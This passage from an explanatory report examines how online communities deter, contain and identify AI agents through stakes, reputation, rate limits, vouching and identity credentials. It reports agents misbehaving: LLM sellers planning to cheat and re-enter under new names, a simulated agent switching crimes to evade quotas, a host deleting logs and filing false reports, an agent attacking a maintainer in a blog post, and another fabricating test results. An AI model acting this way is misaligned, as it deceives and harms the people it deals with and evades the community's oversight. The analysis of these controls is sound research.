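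Stakes also cost honest agents money, because they give up the earnings on the stake in every period, while a cheater loses the stake only once. If those lost earnings are high compared with the agent's impatience, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the slow-change case, Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheater as long as honest work remains profitable. They leave open what happens when the stake is so large that it uses up the whole fee.

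A larger stake also leads an honest agent to put less effort into its work, because extra business is worth less when part of the income goes toward the deposit. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Their model assumes that the market catches every theft and always takes the stake. In practice, as Friedman and Resnick noted about bonds, somebody has to prove the misconduct, and a stake deters less if they often can't.

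### Why a new name can cost more than a damaged one

An agent with a long record may do better to keep its name after an offense than to whitewash, or start again under a new name. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that restarts from almost nothing with one that keeps its name after a bad rating. The second agent's score falls, but the evidence of its years of activity still attracts business.

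In their numerical version of the model, an agent's business equals the square root of F × M. Suppose that F and M are both 1 and that each new rating makes up a tenth of the score. After one theft, F falls to 0.9 and M stays at 1, so the agent keeps about 95% of its business. If it takes a new name instead, both numbers start at 0.01 and it gets 1% of its original business.

A community that simply averages a bad rating into a long record hardly punishes an established offender, and cheating is more attractive when more of the offender's reputation survives it. The formal proof assumes that each level of reputation is equally valuable whether the community averages ratings or forces offenders to restart, which may not be true once agents adapt to the rules. The numerical solutions allow for this adaptation, and under forced restarts cheating was still generally worthwhile at fewer levels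 of reputation.

An established agent loses its whole record if it is banned, so the threat of a ban can deter it when a bad rating, which would lower its score only slightly, would not. However, a ban would be a harsh response to an honest mistake, because the agent would also lose its record of good work.

### A test with language models as sellers

The models above assume that agents calculate which actions benefit them most. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when agents can replace their names and buyers depend on ratings. They simulated an online market in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played all the buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, but buyers found out only after paying. A seller earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality item, $1 for honestly selling a low-quality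 one, and $6 for passing off a low-quality item as high-quality. The agents remembered earlier rounds.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked about their plans. With only ratings to keep them honest, every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, and the rate of intention to return under a new identity was 63.4%. Theory predicts the planned cheating, since a seller has no future business to protect in the last round. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that members don't know when they will leave. Stated plans are weaker evidence than actions, and the questions may have influenced the sellers' answers, but Lei and colleagues also observed sellers re-entering the market.

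In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant, a kind of stake, to each item. A seller who promised high quality deposited $8. A buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the sale and collect the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. On these figures, misrepresenting an item under a warrant no longer pays once buyers challenge more than a quarter of such sales, because 6 − 8p, where p is the share challenged, falls below 4 when p is above 1/4.

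With warrants available, the average number of counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, even though total sales rose from 357 to about 462. Honest trade also became more profitable. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each version had only five runs and the number of counterfeits varied widely between them. In further runs, where sellers could exchange messages and were under financial pressure, counterfeits were rare even without warrants, at 7.4 to 9.8 per run. During a price war, warrants reduced them only from 9.8 to 8.0.

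This is reasonable evidence that a language model told to make a profit will recognize that it can escape a bad reputation by changing its name, and that a deposit can change its behavior. The warrant worked because anyone could see after the sale whether the item matched its description. It is often harder to determine whether an agent's code was careless or its article misleading.

### Communities that pay no fee

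Wikipedia and most open-source projects pay contributors nothing, so f is zero if it means money. Taken literally, Gatta and colleagues' condition implies that reputation can only tempt an agent and never discipline it. But human volunteers clearly care about their standing. Brennan and Pettit (2004) assume that people want others to think well of them and want to avoid disapproval, an idea they trace to Adam Smith. For a person, esteem and privileges such as the right to merge code can take the place of the fee.

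An agent's operator may gain no personal reputation from its work. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, for example, so praise for the agent's code would not have been linked to a name that friends or employers knew. An operator who is only experimenting might still value the account because it gets fixes accepted, but could equally see its loss as an interesting result.

Reviewers in a volunteer community tend to trust contributors with long, clean records and look less closely at their changes. An operator could exploit that trust by using an agent to slip in an advertising link or harmful code. If the operator wants nothing else from the account, f is zero and θ is not, and building a good reputation is only preparation for the abuse. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), which designs a reputation system for a scientific network, lists this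 as a threat separate from whitewashing. It also accepts Friedman and Resnick's conclusion that communities with cheap names must make newcomers pay dues.

Many operators probably do not want a good reputation or anything they could steal. Their agents break rules because of bad instructions or model mistakes, and the prospect of gaining or losing a reputation will not change that. An agent's record can still help the community decide which submissions to read carefully. Friedman and Resnick do not address this use, since they treat reputation as a motive for good behaviour and not as a sign of skill. The record is a good guide only while the agent's model and instructions stay roughly the same.

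Dues also work differently where no money changes hands. In Friedman and Resnick's model, an established member gains when a newcomer loses. A maintainer, however, gains nothing by making a newcomer wait, and has to spend time reviewing the small practice changes newcomers submit to prove themselves. These dues are closer to the slow start that Friedman and Resnick found more wasteful.

The larger difficulty is that most dues in volunteer communities consist of patience and tedious work, which agents can easily supply. In the earlier example of adding shop links to Wikipedia, preparing a believable new account cost a person $40 and an agent's operator $1. The operator is like the wealthy member who hardly notices the entry fee. If a project doubled the number of small fixes it expected before trusting a contributor, the operator's cost might rise to $2, while a student with one free evening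 a week might give up.

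## Limits that work without knowing who the agent is

A community that can neither identify nor deter an offender can still limit what any stranger can do. Software can block a harmful action before it takes effect. Rate limits cap how often strangers can act, and quarantine holds suspect work until someone can review it. The community can also make strangers wait before they join, require a member to vouch for them, or take a deposit that they forfeit if they misbehave.

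Apart from the deposit, these limits work even on an agent that has no memory and isn't deterred by punishment. But they also restrict honest newcomers, because the software can't distinguish newcomers from the agent.

### Refusing the action

*Guardrails Between Agents* found that sanctions did not stop the simulated town's main offender, and it also tested making crime impossible. Study 1 included 21 towns, each run for three game days. In three of them, software checked every action and blocked any use of the four crime tools. The agents in those towns attempted 87 crimes and completed none. Anchor, whose profile told it to create conflict, made 73 of the attempts.

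The design guarantees zero crimes because the software blocks them. This result is also less striking than it seems, because one of the three towns without controls had no crimes either.

One of the three protected towns still collapsed, which in this study means that fewer than five of the ten agents survived. The deaths were from lack of energy, not violence. Agents in Study 1 often kept working but stopped recharging, even when they had credits to pay for it. For Study 2, the researchers added an automatic recharge for agents that had credits, and none of the five protected towns collapsed or had any crimes.

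Another twelve towns in Study 1 allowed a few crimes. Each crime had a quota based on Australian crime rates, multiplied by a number from 1 to 100, and the software kept every town within its quotas. In one town, the agents used up the quota for intimidation and started punching each other instead. A community that blocks one kind of abuse can expect agents to switch to another, so it has to cover the alternatives too.

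Blocking tools hindered honest agents little in this town, because the researchers removed only 4 of the 39 and chose them because using them was a crime, though they did not measure the effect on honest agents. For comparison, they cite CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted text from steering an agent. Agents completed 84% of a set of test tasks without CaMeL, 77% with it, and 67% with a stricter version.

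### Rules that a machine can decide

The town's software could block a punch because punching was a separate tool. It could check which agent had called the tool and how many times it had done so before. It couldn't assess what a permitted message would mean to the agents who read it, so agents could still insult or mislead each other, or plot against another agent. The study did not count these harms.

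Software can't reliably enforce most of a volunteer community's norms. It can enforce "no more than two open submissions" or "the tests must pass", but not "be civil", "represent your sources fairly" or matplotlib's requirement that a human understand the code. The agent MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh by searching the web and publishing a blog post, both of which its operator wanted it to be able to do. To prevent the attack, a filter on its tools would have had to block all blogging or judge whether a particular post was unfair.

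Communities often enforce a rule that software can check in place of the one they care about. For example, a forum that wants thoughtful members may require accounts to be at least a year old. The software will apply that rule perfectly, but it will turn away thoughtful people with new accounts and admit careless ones with old accounts.

### When the host cheats

Blocking also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the software. In the first three studies, one trustworthy program checked every action and kept the only log. Study 4 divided the ten agents among three organisations and made the organisation that included Anchor the host. The host ran the software that blocked crimes, held the log and judged every report. It was honest in some runs, but in others it let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from the log, and filed false reports against the other two organisations' agents.

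The researchers compared this arrangement with a shared record. Each organisation ran its own check, and an action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's found a signed record of the crime. The table gives totals for five runs of two game days in each condition.

| Who checked actions and reports | Crimes | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
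|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Every organisation, one cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Under the cheating host, agents filed 42 genuine complaints and the host upheld none. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. Each of the 55 false reports led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

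These totals are closer to a demonstration than a test. The researchers scripted the cheating and expected these results from the design. They also gave agents no way to attack the shared record. Only one organisation cheated. Under the rule for reports, two organisations cheating together could presumably still convict an agent belonging to the third.

The researchers expected the host's victims to give up on reporting, but agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. No agent proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation.

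An honest central host prevented crime as well as the shared record did. A software project that trusts GitHub to apply its settings therefore gains little from a shared record. The case for a shared record is stronger where rival companies' agents meet on a platform that one of the companies owns.

### Rate limits and quarantine

*Deliberative Curation*, the proposal for a knowledge base that agents maintain together, relies on containment because agents may not remember a sanction and because a ban has almost no social consequences for them. A person banned from Wikipedia, by contrast, may lose friends and standing. Johnson still expects sanctions to deter some agents that have memory and some operators who pay attention.

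The proposed sanctions run from a warning through rate limits and suspended privileges to a ban, with serious violations counting for more. Agents and operators can look up their status, so Johnson does not accept ignorance as an excuse. The system notifies the operator at the higher levels. Rate limits matter more for agents than for people because agents can produce contributions so easily, and a rate limit makes each one take time.

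Quarantine is for agents that seem broken rather than hostile. Johnson would tell the two apart by their errors. Random badly formatted or duplicate submissions suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour bad material suggest intent. A quarantined agent's votes count for less and its work goes into a low-priority queue, but its violation count does not rise, so it can return to full standing after a repair. If the operator doesn't fix it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. A hostile operator could perhaps delay those sanctions by making an agent's errors look random.

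An honest newcomer would start out in much the same position as a broken agent. New contributors' work goes into a separate queue for closer scrutiny, their votes carry the minimum weight, and they can't review or dispute anything.

Johnson's simulation did not test the sanctions because no agent accumulated enough violations to trigger even the first one. Switching sanctions off changed none of the results across 30 runs in each of two scenarios. Johnson suggests that the reputation system had already reduced the bad agents' influence, or that the thresholds were too lenient. The results include a rate at which honest and broken agents wrongly received serious sanctions, which was 3.3% in the milder scenario. But the rate is the same with sanctions switched off, so it is unclear what it measures.

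On 17 June 2026, GitHub brought a simple rate limit into wide use by letting projects cap the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that a person without write access can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Someone who reaches the cap must close one or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub let organisations set the cap for all their projects at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

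GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that an agent's pull requests count towards the limit of the account it uses. The post quotes maintainers who welcome the cap, including Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, who says that knowing a contributor hasn't just opened five or ten bad pull requests "makes it much easier to want to look". The post gives no figures on how the cap changed the volume or quality of submissions, and it acknowledges that a per-project cap doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of projects.

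A cap may not stop most of the unwanted work. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, from 1,074 authors. One author had opened 52, but the median was one.

If each of these authors could have opened only one pull request ever, 1,074 pull requests would still have arrived, and the limit would have prevented the other 712 (40%). GitHub's cap is weaker because it applies separately to each project and lets an author open another pull request once one is closed.

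The monthly number of flagged pull requests rose from 62 in January to 342 in May. It was 327 in June, when the cap became available, and 335 in July. The rise stopped, but the cap may not be the reason. The study did not examine which projects used the cap, and two projects supplied 42% of the sample. The count also depends on maintainers choosing to add a label.

### Waiting periods and vouching

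A rate limit lets a newcomer make at least one attempt. Some communities now require newcomers to wait, or to find someone to vouch for them, before they can take part.

On 24 October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum about open-source software, announced that they would no longer accept projects that use AI, were made by AI or are intended for AI. They also added entry requirements that apply to everyone. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a project must be at least a year old, actively maintained and under a recognised open-source licence, with an existing community and "subjectively 3+" contributors. The person posting needs a Reddit account at least a year old and a significant record of contributions. Registered non-profits can skip the project and account minimums with prior approval.

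The rules excluded some people who had nothing to do with AI. One user had maintained a package for nine years without using AI, but no longer qualified because nobody else contributed to it. Because the moderators could not tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones, they also told people who don't speak English to find another community. One moderator publicly disagreed with that rule and said they had learned of the changes only from moderation notices.

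The moderators permanently ban anyone who tries to post and then asks them for an exception. They justified this by estimating that they would otherwise receive about twenty such requests a day. The penalty is much harsher for a person with one long-standing account than for an operator with several.

The age requirement is easy to check, but Wolvereness, the moderator who announced the rules, acknowledged that there was no objective way to apply the ban on AI and left removals to the moderators' discretion. *'Tokens Are Cheap'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that critics of the rule point out that many well-known projects now use AI, including the Linux kernel. It describes the forum as broadly receptive, with many exceptions. The day the rules came out, dissatisfied users founded r/TrueOpenSource, which tolerates AI, and Wolvereness wished it well. No figures show whether the rules reduced AI-generated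 posts or how many genuine newcomers they turned away.

GitHub has adopted a milder version of the age requirement. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that since 28 October maintainers have been able to exempt contributors from the cap if their accounts are old enough or they have had enough pull requests merged in the project. People with new accounts can still contribute, but not as much at once. The article found no data on how maintainers use the exemption.

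Agents can also easily meet a waiting period for new accounts, since an operator can register accounts today and leave them unused for a year.

A vouching requirement is harder to get past by waiting, because an existing member has to decide whether to let the newcomer in. Mitchell Hashimoto built Vouch for projects flooded with worthless AI-generated pull requests. The tool lets contributors approve or "denounce" other users. According to Willison (2026), users without approval can't contribute, and each project decides who may approve them and on what grounds. Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, uses Vouch.

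Approvals work better than denunciations against a returning agent, because a denounced operator can come back under another name, but that name won't have approval. Projects can also read each other's lists, so that approval in one automatically carries over to another. This saves honest contributors from starting over each time, but an agent that deceives one project then gets into every project that accepts its list. A mistaken denunciation can spread the same way. Vouch is a self-described experiment, and no published figures show how it has affected volume or newcomers. Its obvious drawback is that newcomers who know nobody in a project must first persuade someone to pay attention to them.

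Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that entry limits reduce the volume of poor submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. He gives the examples of the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, and the Shai-Hulud worm. In both cases, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that projects already trusted, so limits on strangers would not have stopped them.

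*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects, such as tldraw and Flue, that refuse all outside pull requests, partly because AI usually wrote them. Their maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the code. Since February, GitHub has let any project turn off pull requests or accept them only from people with write access (GitHub, 2026). In June, it added a similar restriction on opening issues, the reports in which users describe bugs or suggest changes (GitHub, 2026). Refusing all outside pull requests works against every unidentified agent, but it also prevents newcomers from earning trust by submitting good code.

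### Deposits

None of the 2026 rules these communities describe requires newcomers to pay. With deposits, someone has to judge each case of misconduct, and volunteers turned to entry limits because they lacked time to judge submissions. Even a small deposit would also exclude honest newcomers who can't easily pay online.

Johnson comes closest to proposing such a limit. In *Deliberative Curation*, new identities have very little voting weight, but an operator who created thousands of them could still outvote established members. Johnson therefore recommends registration costs for operators and limits on how fast anyone can create identities, but does not work out how large the costs should be.

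A community that pays for contributions can stop paying. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl ended its rewards for security reports after a surge of AI-generated reports, each of which took hours to check. This works without identifying any agent, but honest researchers lose the reward too.

### Who pays for the limits

The main objection to all of these limits is that they punish people who have done nothing wrong. A ban responds to a specific offence, but a newcomer who fails an account-age requirement has committed none and can only wait. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and gives this as the reason for making its controls optional.

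Maintainers reply that reviewers' time is limited and that honest newcomers already suffer when it runs out. An agent can produce a pull request in seconds, but a person still needs about as long as before to review it. Leaving submissions uncapped does little for a newcomer whose careful fix sits unread behind fifty careless ones. In GitHub's post on the cap, Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says the cap lets the project keep accepting outside work at a level its maintainers can handle.

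Whether a limit helps newcomers as a group depends on how many poor submissions it removes for each good one. Suppose, for illustration, that a project receives 100 pull requests a month from strangers, 20 of them good. The maintainers have time to read 25 and can't tell which are good without reading them. Requiring accounts to be at least a year old would exclude 12 of the 20 good ones.

| | Good ones admitted | Poor ones admitted | Good ones read, on average |
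|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| One-year minimum, few agents have old accounts | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| One-year minimum, most agents have old accounts | 8 | 56 | 3 |

In the second row, the maintainers read more good work than before, even though the rule unfairly excludes most good newcomers. In the third row, operators have registered accounts early to prepare for the rule, and it leaves both the project and its newcomers worse off. A limit that worked at first could therefore become harmful as operators adapt. No community has published the numbers needed to tell which row describes it.

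Getting work accepted seems to have become harder for newcomers before most of these limits existed. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects which found that the number of pull requests rose in 2025 while the share that maintainers merged fell, with a larger drop for one-time contributors than for others. This may be because maintainers became more suspicious of strangers or because strangers' work got worse.

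Pipeline Mag suggests checking the code instead of the sender. A program can reject a change that fails to build or duplicates an existing one, regardless of who sent it, and GitHub has considered letting projects require a link to an existing issue. Such checks are fairer to newcomers, but they may not catch much. By Pipeline Mag's count, maintainers gave build failure as a reason for only 42 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests and duplication for 76. They gave no reason for 439, so the true numbers could be higher. An agent can also run the same checks before submitting, and the maintainer would still have to read code that builds but isn't worth having.

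## Tying an agent's identifier to something that lasts

Identity binding ties an agent's visible identifier to something hard to replace, such as a verified operator. This could help a community tell honest newcomers from a banned agent using a new name.

How well this works depends on what the identifier is tied to. Anyone can make a new cryptographic key in a moment. A model is harder to replace, but thousands of unrelated agents may share it. A verified operator or a unique human being is even harder to replace. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, recommends binding an identity to the operator, the service address, the model or software version, the authority over a wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Most of these can change while the operator stays the same, so a community that wants a ban to last has to decide which of them the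 ban applies to.

### From credential to revocation

The main proposals rely on digital signatures. A signer has two linked keys, a private one that they keep secret and a public one that anyone may see. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes a single character of the message, the check fails. As long as the signature scheme is sound and the private key stays secret, a valid signature proves that the key's holder signed the message, but not who the holder is or how many other keys they have.

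A credential, which is a statement about the holder signed by someone else (the issuer), fills part of that gap. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of credentials for agents that act on a person's behalf. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols people already use to log in to one website through another and to let an app read their calendar.

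Suppose Maya wants her agent to send code to a software project. She logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token with information about her. She registers the agent there, and the agent gets its own token with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits. Maya then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It lists what the agent may do, such as opening pull requests, and gives an expiry date and an address where anyone can check whether she has withdrawn it.

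When the agent submits a change, it signs the submission and attaches the tokens. The project's software checks the signatures and confirms that the tokens belong together, that they are still valid, and that Maya has allowed this kind of action. A week later, a maintainer discovers that the agent made up its test results. The project's log links the submission to the agent and, through the delegation token, to Maya's account with the provider, so the maintainer knows where to complain.

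Maya can respond to the complaint by revoking the delegation token, which will make the agent fail the project's next check. If she ignores the complaint, the project can refuse the agent without her help. But if the project blocks only the agent's identifier, Maya can register another agent. If it blocks Maya's identifier, it keeps out every agent that acts for her, including any she creates later.

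Even a block on Maya depends on how well the provider can identify her. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity. If the provider knows Maya only by an email address, she can evade the block by opening another account. Their paper proposes a design and reports no trial with real agents.

Revocation also takes time to spread. A project that checks with the provider before every action learns of a revocation at once, but it tells the provider everything the agent does there. If the project checks once a day, a revoked agent may keep working until the next check. Issuers can make these checks unnecessary by issuing credentials that expire quickly and no longer renewing them for an agent they want to revoke.

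### Identifiers for a single run

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, had earlier proposed something like an aircraft's tail number, with which an investigator can look up the history of one particular Boeing 747. An ID in their scheme has a unique identifier and a set of attributes, such as safety documents or a record of past incidents. The identifier has the form

system_identifier:instance_identifier

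where an instance is roughly one chat session. All sessions on the same version of a system share the first part. The company that runs the AI for its users issues the ID, and the AI presents it to each service it deals with.

In one scenario, an agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums. Each forum reports the same ID to the company running the agent, so the company can see that the complaints are about one agent and switch it off. Without a shared ID, a forum can only block the agent from its own site, and the agent can carry on at the next one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such IDs to the process numbers an operating system uses to monitor and restrict individual programs. It also warns that people could steal agents' IDs.

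Chan and colleagues consider three attacks on an ID. Someone could alter it in transit, forge one in the company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and signatures protect against forgery. To prevent the third attack, the company has to bind the ID to the agent's output. It could do this by adapting existing standards for recording where a picture or text came from.

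The larger difficulty for a community that wants to ban an agent is that sessions don't last, and a new chat gets a new ID. Chan and colleagues suggest linking sessions by having a reloaded conversation keep its ID and having an agent's ID list any agents that it created or that created it. They admit that a user could break these links by copying an old conversation into a new session. An OpenClaw agent routinely does something similar, since the program starts a new session and loads the notes from earlier ones.

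An agent's lasting link is therefore to its user. An ID could include a user's record of incidents across all their agents. But Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate to attach a user identifier only where the stakes are high, such as when an AI system controls critical infrastructure, and an encyclopedia edit would rarely meet that condition.

The scheme also leaves out people who run agents on their own computers, since there is no company to issue the ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites. These people would then not have to use a company's agent, but if the service gave an ID to anyone who asked, IDs would be easy to replace. The matplotlib agent ran on models from several companies, so no single company could have issued an ID for all of its work.

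### Bots that sign their web requests

Websites have a simpler version of the same problem with the bots that fetch their pages. A bot usually sends its name in a line of text with each request, and South and colleagues give the example of sites that refuse any bot called GPTBot, the name OpenAI uses. But Chan and colleagues point out that any attacker can copy such a name.

A signature makes a bot's name hard to copy. The operator publishes a public key on its own web domain. The bot uses the matching private key to sign each request, along with the time and the site's address. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Because the signature covers the time and address, nobody can record the request and reuse it later or on another site.

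The signature ties the bot to a web domain. This works for a well-known company, which would not abandon its domain to escape a ban, but an unknown operator can register another domain for about ten dollars. The signature also doesn't show which of a company's customers sent the bot. Unless the company adds that information, a site that wants to keep out one customer's agent has to block all the company's agents.

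### One credential per person

A personhood credential ties an account to a human being without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) sets two requirements. The first is that an issuer gives each person at most one credential. For example, a state could offer one to everyone with a tax number. The second is that nobody can trace where a person uses the credential or link their accounts on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

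These requirements seem to conflict, because a site has to recognise a banned person whom it can't identify. One way to meet both is for the holder's device to keep a secret number and compute

pseudonym = H(secret, name of the site)

H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is impractical to reverse. The device sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the site verify that the secret belongs to a valid credential without learning the secret or anything else about the holder. Someone who returns to Wikipedia after a ban produces the same pseudonym as before, so the site can refuse it. The same person has a different pseudonym on GitHub, and nobody can match the two.

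The result resembles Friedman and Resnick's once-only identifier. Adler and colleagues extend it to agents by letting people use their credentials to vouch for the agents. If an agent causes harm and the person behind it does nothing, the site can suspend that person's ability to vouch for any agent. The person can't get around this with a new key, account or model. A site can also tell that one unnamed person is behind several agents, and limit how many accounts each person may have.

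The limit of one credential applies to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single body controls who may take part. If a site accepts five issuers and an offender qualifies with all of them, a ban removes one of the offender's five possible identities. The site could accept fewer issuers, but that would turn away people who qualify only with the others.

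Lost credentials create another loophole. Issuers need a way to replace them when people lose their phones, but if the replacement contains a new secret, all of the person's pseudonyms change and their old bans no longer apply. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer that replaces credentials too easily may be unable to enforce its own limit.

A personhood credential also leaves the offender anonymous. The community can keep the person out but can't ask them to pay for the damage. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing an agent's owner requires knowing who the owner is, which the credential alone doesn't reveal. They argue for personhood credentials in general rather than for a particular system, but mention British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant existing example.

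### Fingerprints of a model and its behaviour

None of these credentials prevents an operator from earning trust with a careful model and then replacing it with a careless one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-layer framework for detecting such swaps.

The algorithmic fingerprint contains a hash of the model's weights, along with its architecture and version. The behavioural fingerprint records how the agent performs over a period, such as how quickly it responds and how often it refuses a request. The cryptographic identity is an identifier derived from the agent's public key. The delegation layer is a signed record of who owns the agent, what the owner allows it to do, and between which dates.

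The hash alone can't expose a swap. The weights stay secret after registration, so nobody outside can compute the hash again and compare. The framework looks for changes in behaviour instead. It reports a mismatch when, for at least one measure,

|observed − baseline| > τ

where τ is the tolerance for that measure. In the paper's example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. With a tolerance of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, a rise to 280 triggers an alert and a rise to 230 does not.

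Ramil and colleagues prove that the framework detects any swap that moves a measure beyond its tolerance. This is close to true by definition, and they acknowledge that a stealthy swap can stay within every tolerance. A slow network can also set off a false alarm. The fingerprints would work poorly for many ordinary agents. OpenClaw may change models whenever a provider's service fails, which could look like tampering. An operator who rents a commercial model can't hash the weights without access to them. Agents on the same model release also share a hash, so a community that banned one agent by its hash would ban them all.

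The delegation layer can delay an agent's actions so that the owner has time to revoke its permission before a harmful one takes effect. In the example, the agent's trades above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, on the shared ledger that records them. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has about 44 blocks, or nearly nine minutes, to notice a trade and revoke the permission. If the owner revokes it later than that, the trade may go through first.

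Ramil and colleagues proved their theorems and illustrated them with this example. They list existing software that could be used to build the system, but they did not build it or measure anything. Their impersonation theorem shows that nobody can pose as a registered agent without its private key, but one operator could still register a thousand agents. To prevent that, they rely on the registration fee, which they expect to make mass registration prohibitively expensive.

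### A lasting name on a public ledger

Operators have already tested that expectation on a large scale. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together and nobody can secretly change. It has three registries, one each for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work. It came into use on Ethereum's main network in January 2026, though the blockchain company Quicknode (2026) still listed it as a draft in May.

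In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They checked whether each agent had a valid registration file with a service address where others could use it. They also looked for reviewers who appeared to be working together or to belong to one party.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Agents with a valid file and a service address | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no valid feedback apart from flagged reviews |
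|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The fee did not prevent mass registration. Ethereum received more than 13,000 registrations on the first day, and 48% of the agents there were registered in batches. One percent of the wallets owned 58.5% of those agents.

The ratings were not very useful either. The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a second wallet. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. The registry for independent checks might have helped, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks.

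An ERC-8004 name stays on the ledger with its ratings even if the agent loses its memory or moves to another model. But the standard doesn't require a link to a verified person or company, so there may be no one who bears the consequences of misconduct. Gatta and colleagues call this kind of persistence "protocol identity" and accountability "economic identity", and point out that ERC-8004 provides only the first.

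A temporary identifier can also make someone accountable. A session ID in Chan and colleagues' scheme lasts only as long as the chat, but if the company that issued it knows its customer, a complaint can reach the person responsible.

Owners can also sell a persistent name. In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each agent is a token that its owner can transfer. A buyer who has never done any work can therefore acquire an agent with a good record. The ledger records the transfer, so a careful customer could ignore ratings from before the sale.

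A lasting name can still be useful when nobody can find the agent's owner, if something valuable is attached to the name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship to pay for harm it caused when the owner is out of reach. The paper suggests that courts could seize an agent's working capital in the same way. This works for ships because they are expensive and nobody can copy them. It would work for an agent with a large deposit under its registered name, but not for one with an empty wallet.

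### Ways around a ban

The table compares what would happen under each scheme if a banned operator got a new key, used somebody else's credential or changed the agent's model.

| Scheme | New key after a ban | Sold or lent credential | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session ID | Each session has a new ID anyway, so the ban depends on the company's link to the user | The borrower's misconduct counts against the lender | Shows in the ID, but another company's model has an unrelated ID |
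| Delegation from a user | The ban holds if it covers the user and the provider has checked who that is | Complaints go to the seller | Shows only if the agent's token lists the model and someone updates it |
| Signed web requests | The operator also needs a new domain | The buyer of a domain takes over its standing | Doesn't show |
| Personhood credential | The ban holds, but only for one issuer's credential | The ban falls on the seller, and the buyer needs another credential | Doesn't show |
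| Four-layer framework | The ban holds only if it covers an owner who can't easily get a new identifier | The buyer of a key passes the signature check | Shows if behaviour changes enough |
| ERC-8004 | A new registration starts with a clean record | The buyer gets the agent's record, but the ledger shows the sale | Doesn't show |

Only delegation from a well-verified user and the personhood credential make a ban hard to escape with a new key, and people can undermine both by selling or lending their credentials. Where sites set no limit on the use of a credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI.

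The protection a credential gives depends on its black-market price. In the earlier example of shop links on Wikipedia, the agent's operator would still profit from returning after a ban unless a credential cost more than about $50. Somebody who never edits Wikipedia might sell for less, because a ban there wouldn't affect them. The scheme's privacy makes this worse, because nobody can link the seller's pseudonyms, so a ban on Wikipedia can't carry over to a site the seller does care about.

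Issuers can make selling credentials less attractive by requiring holders to renew them regularly, for instance by showing a passport again. A buyer then has to go back to the seller for each renewal, but honest holders have to renew just as often.

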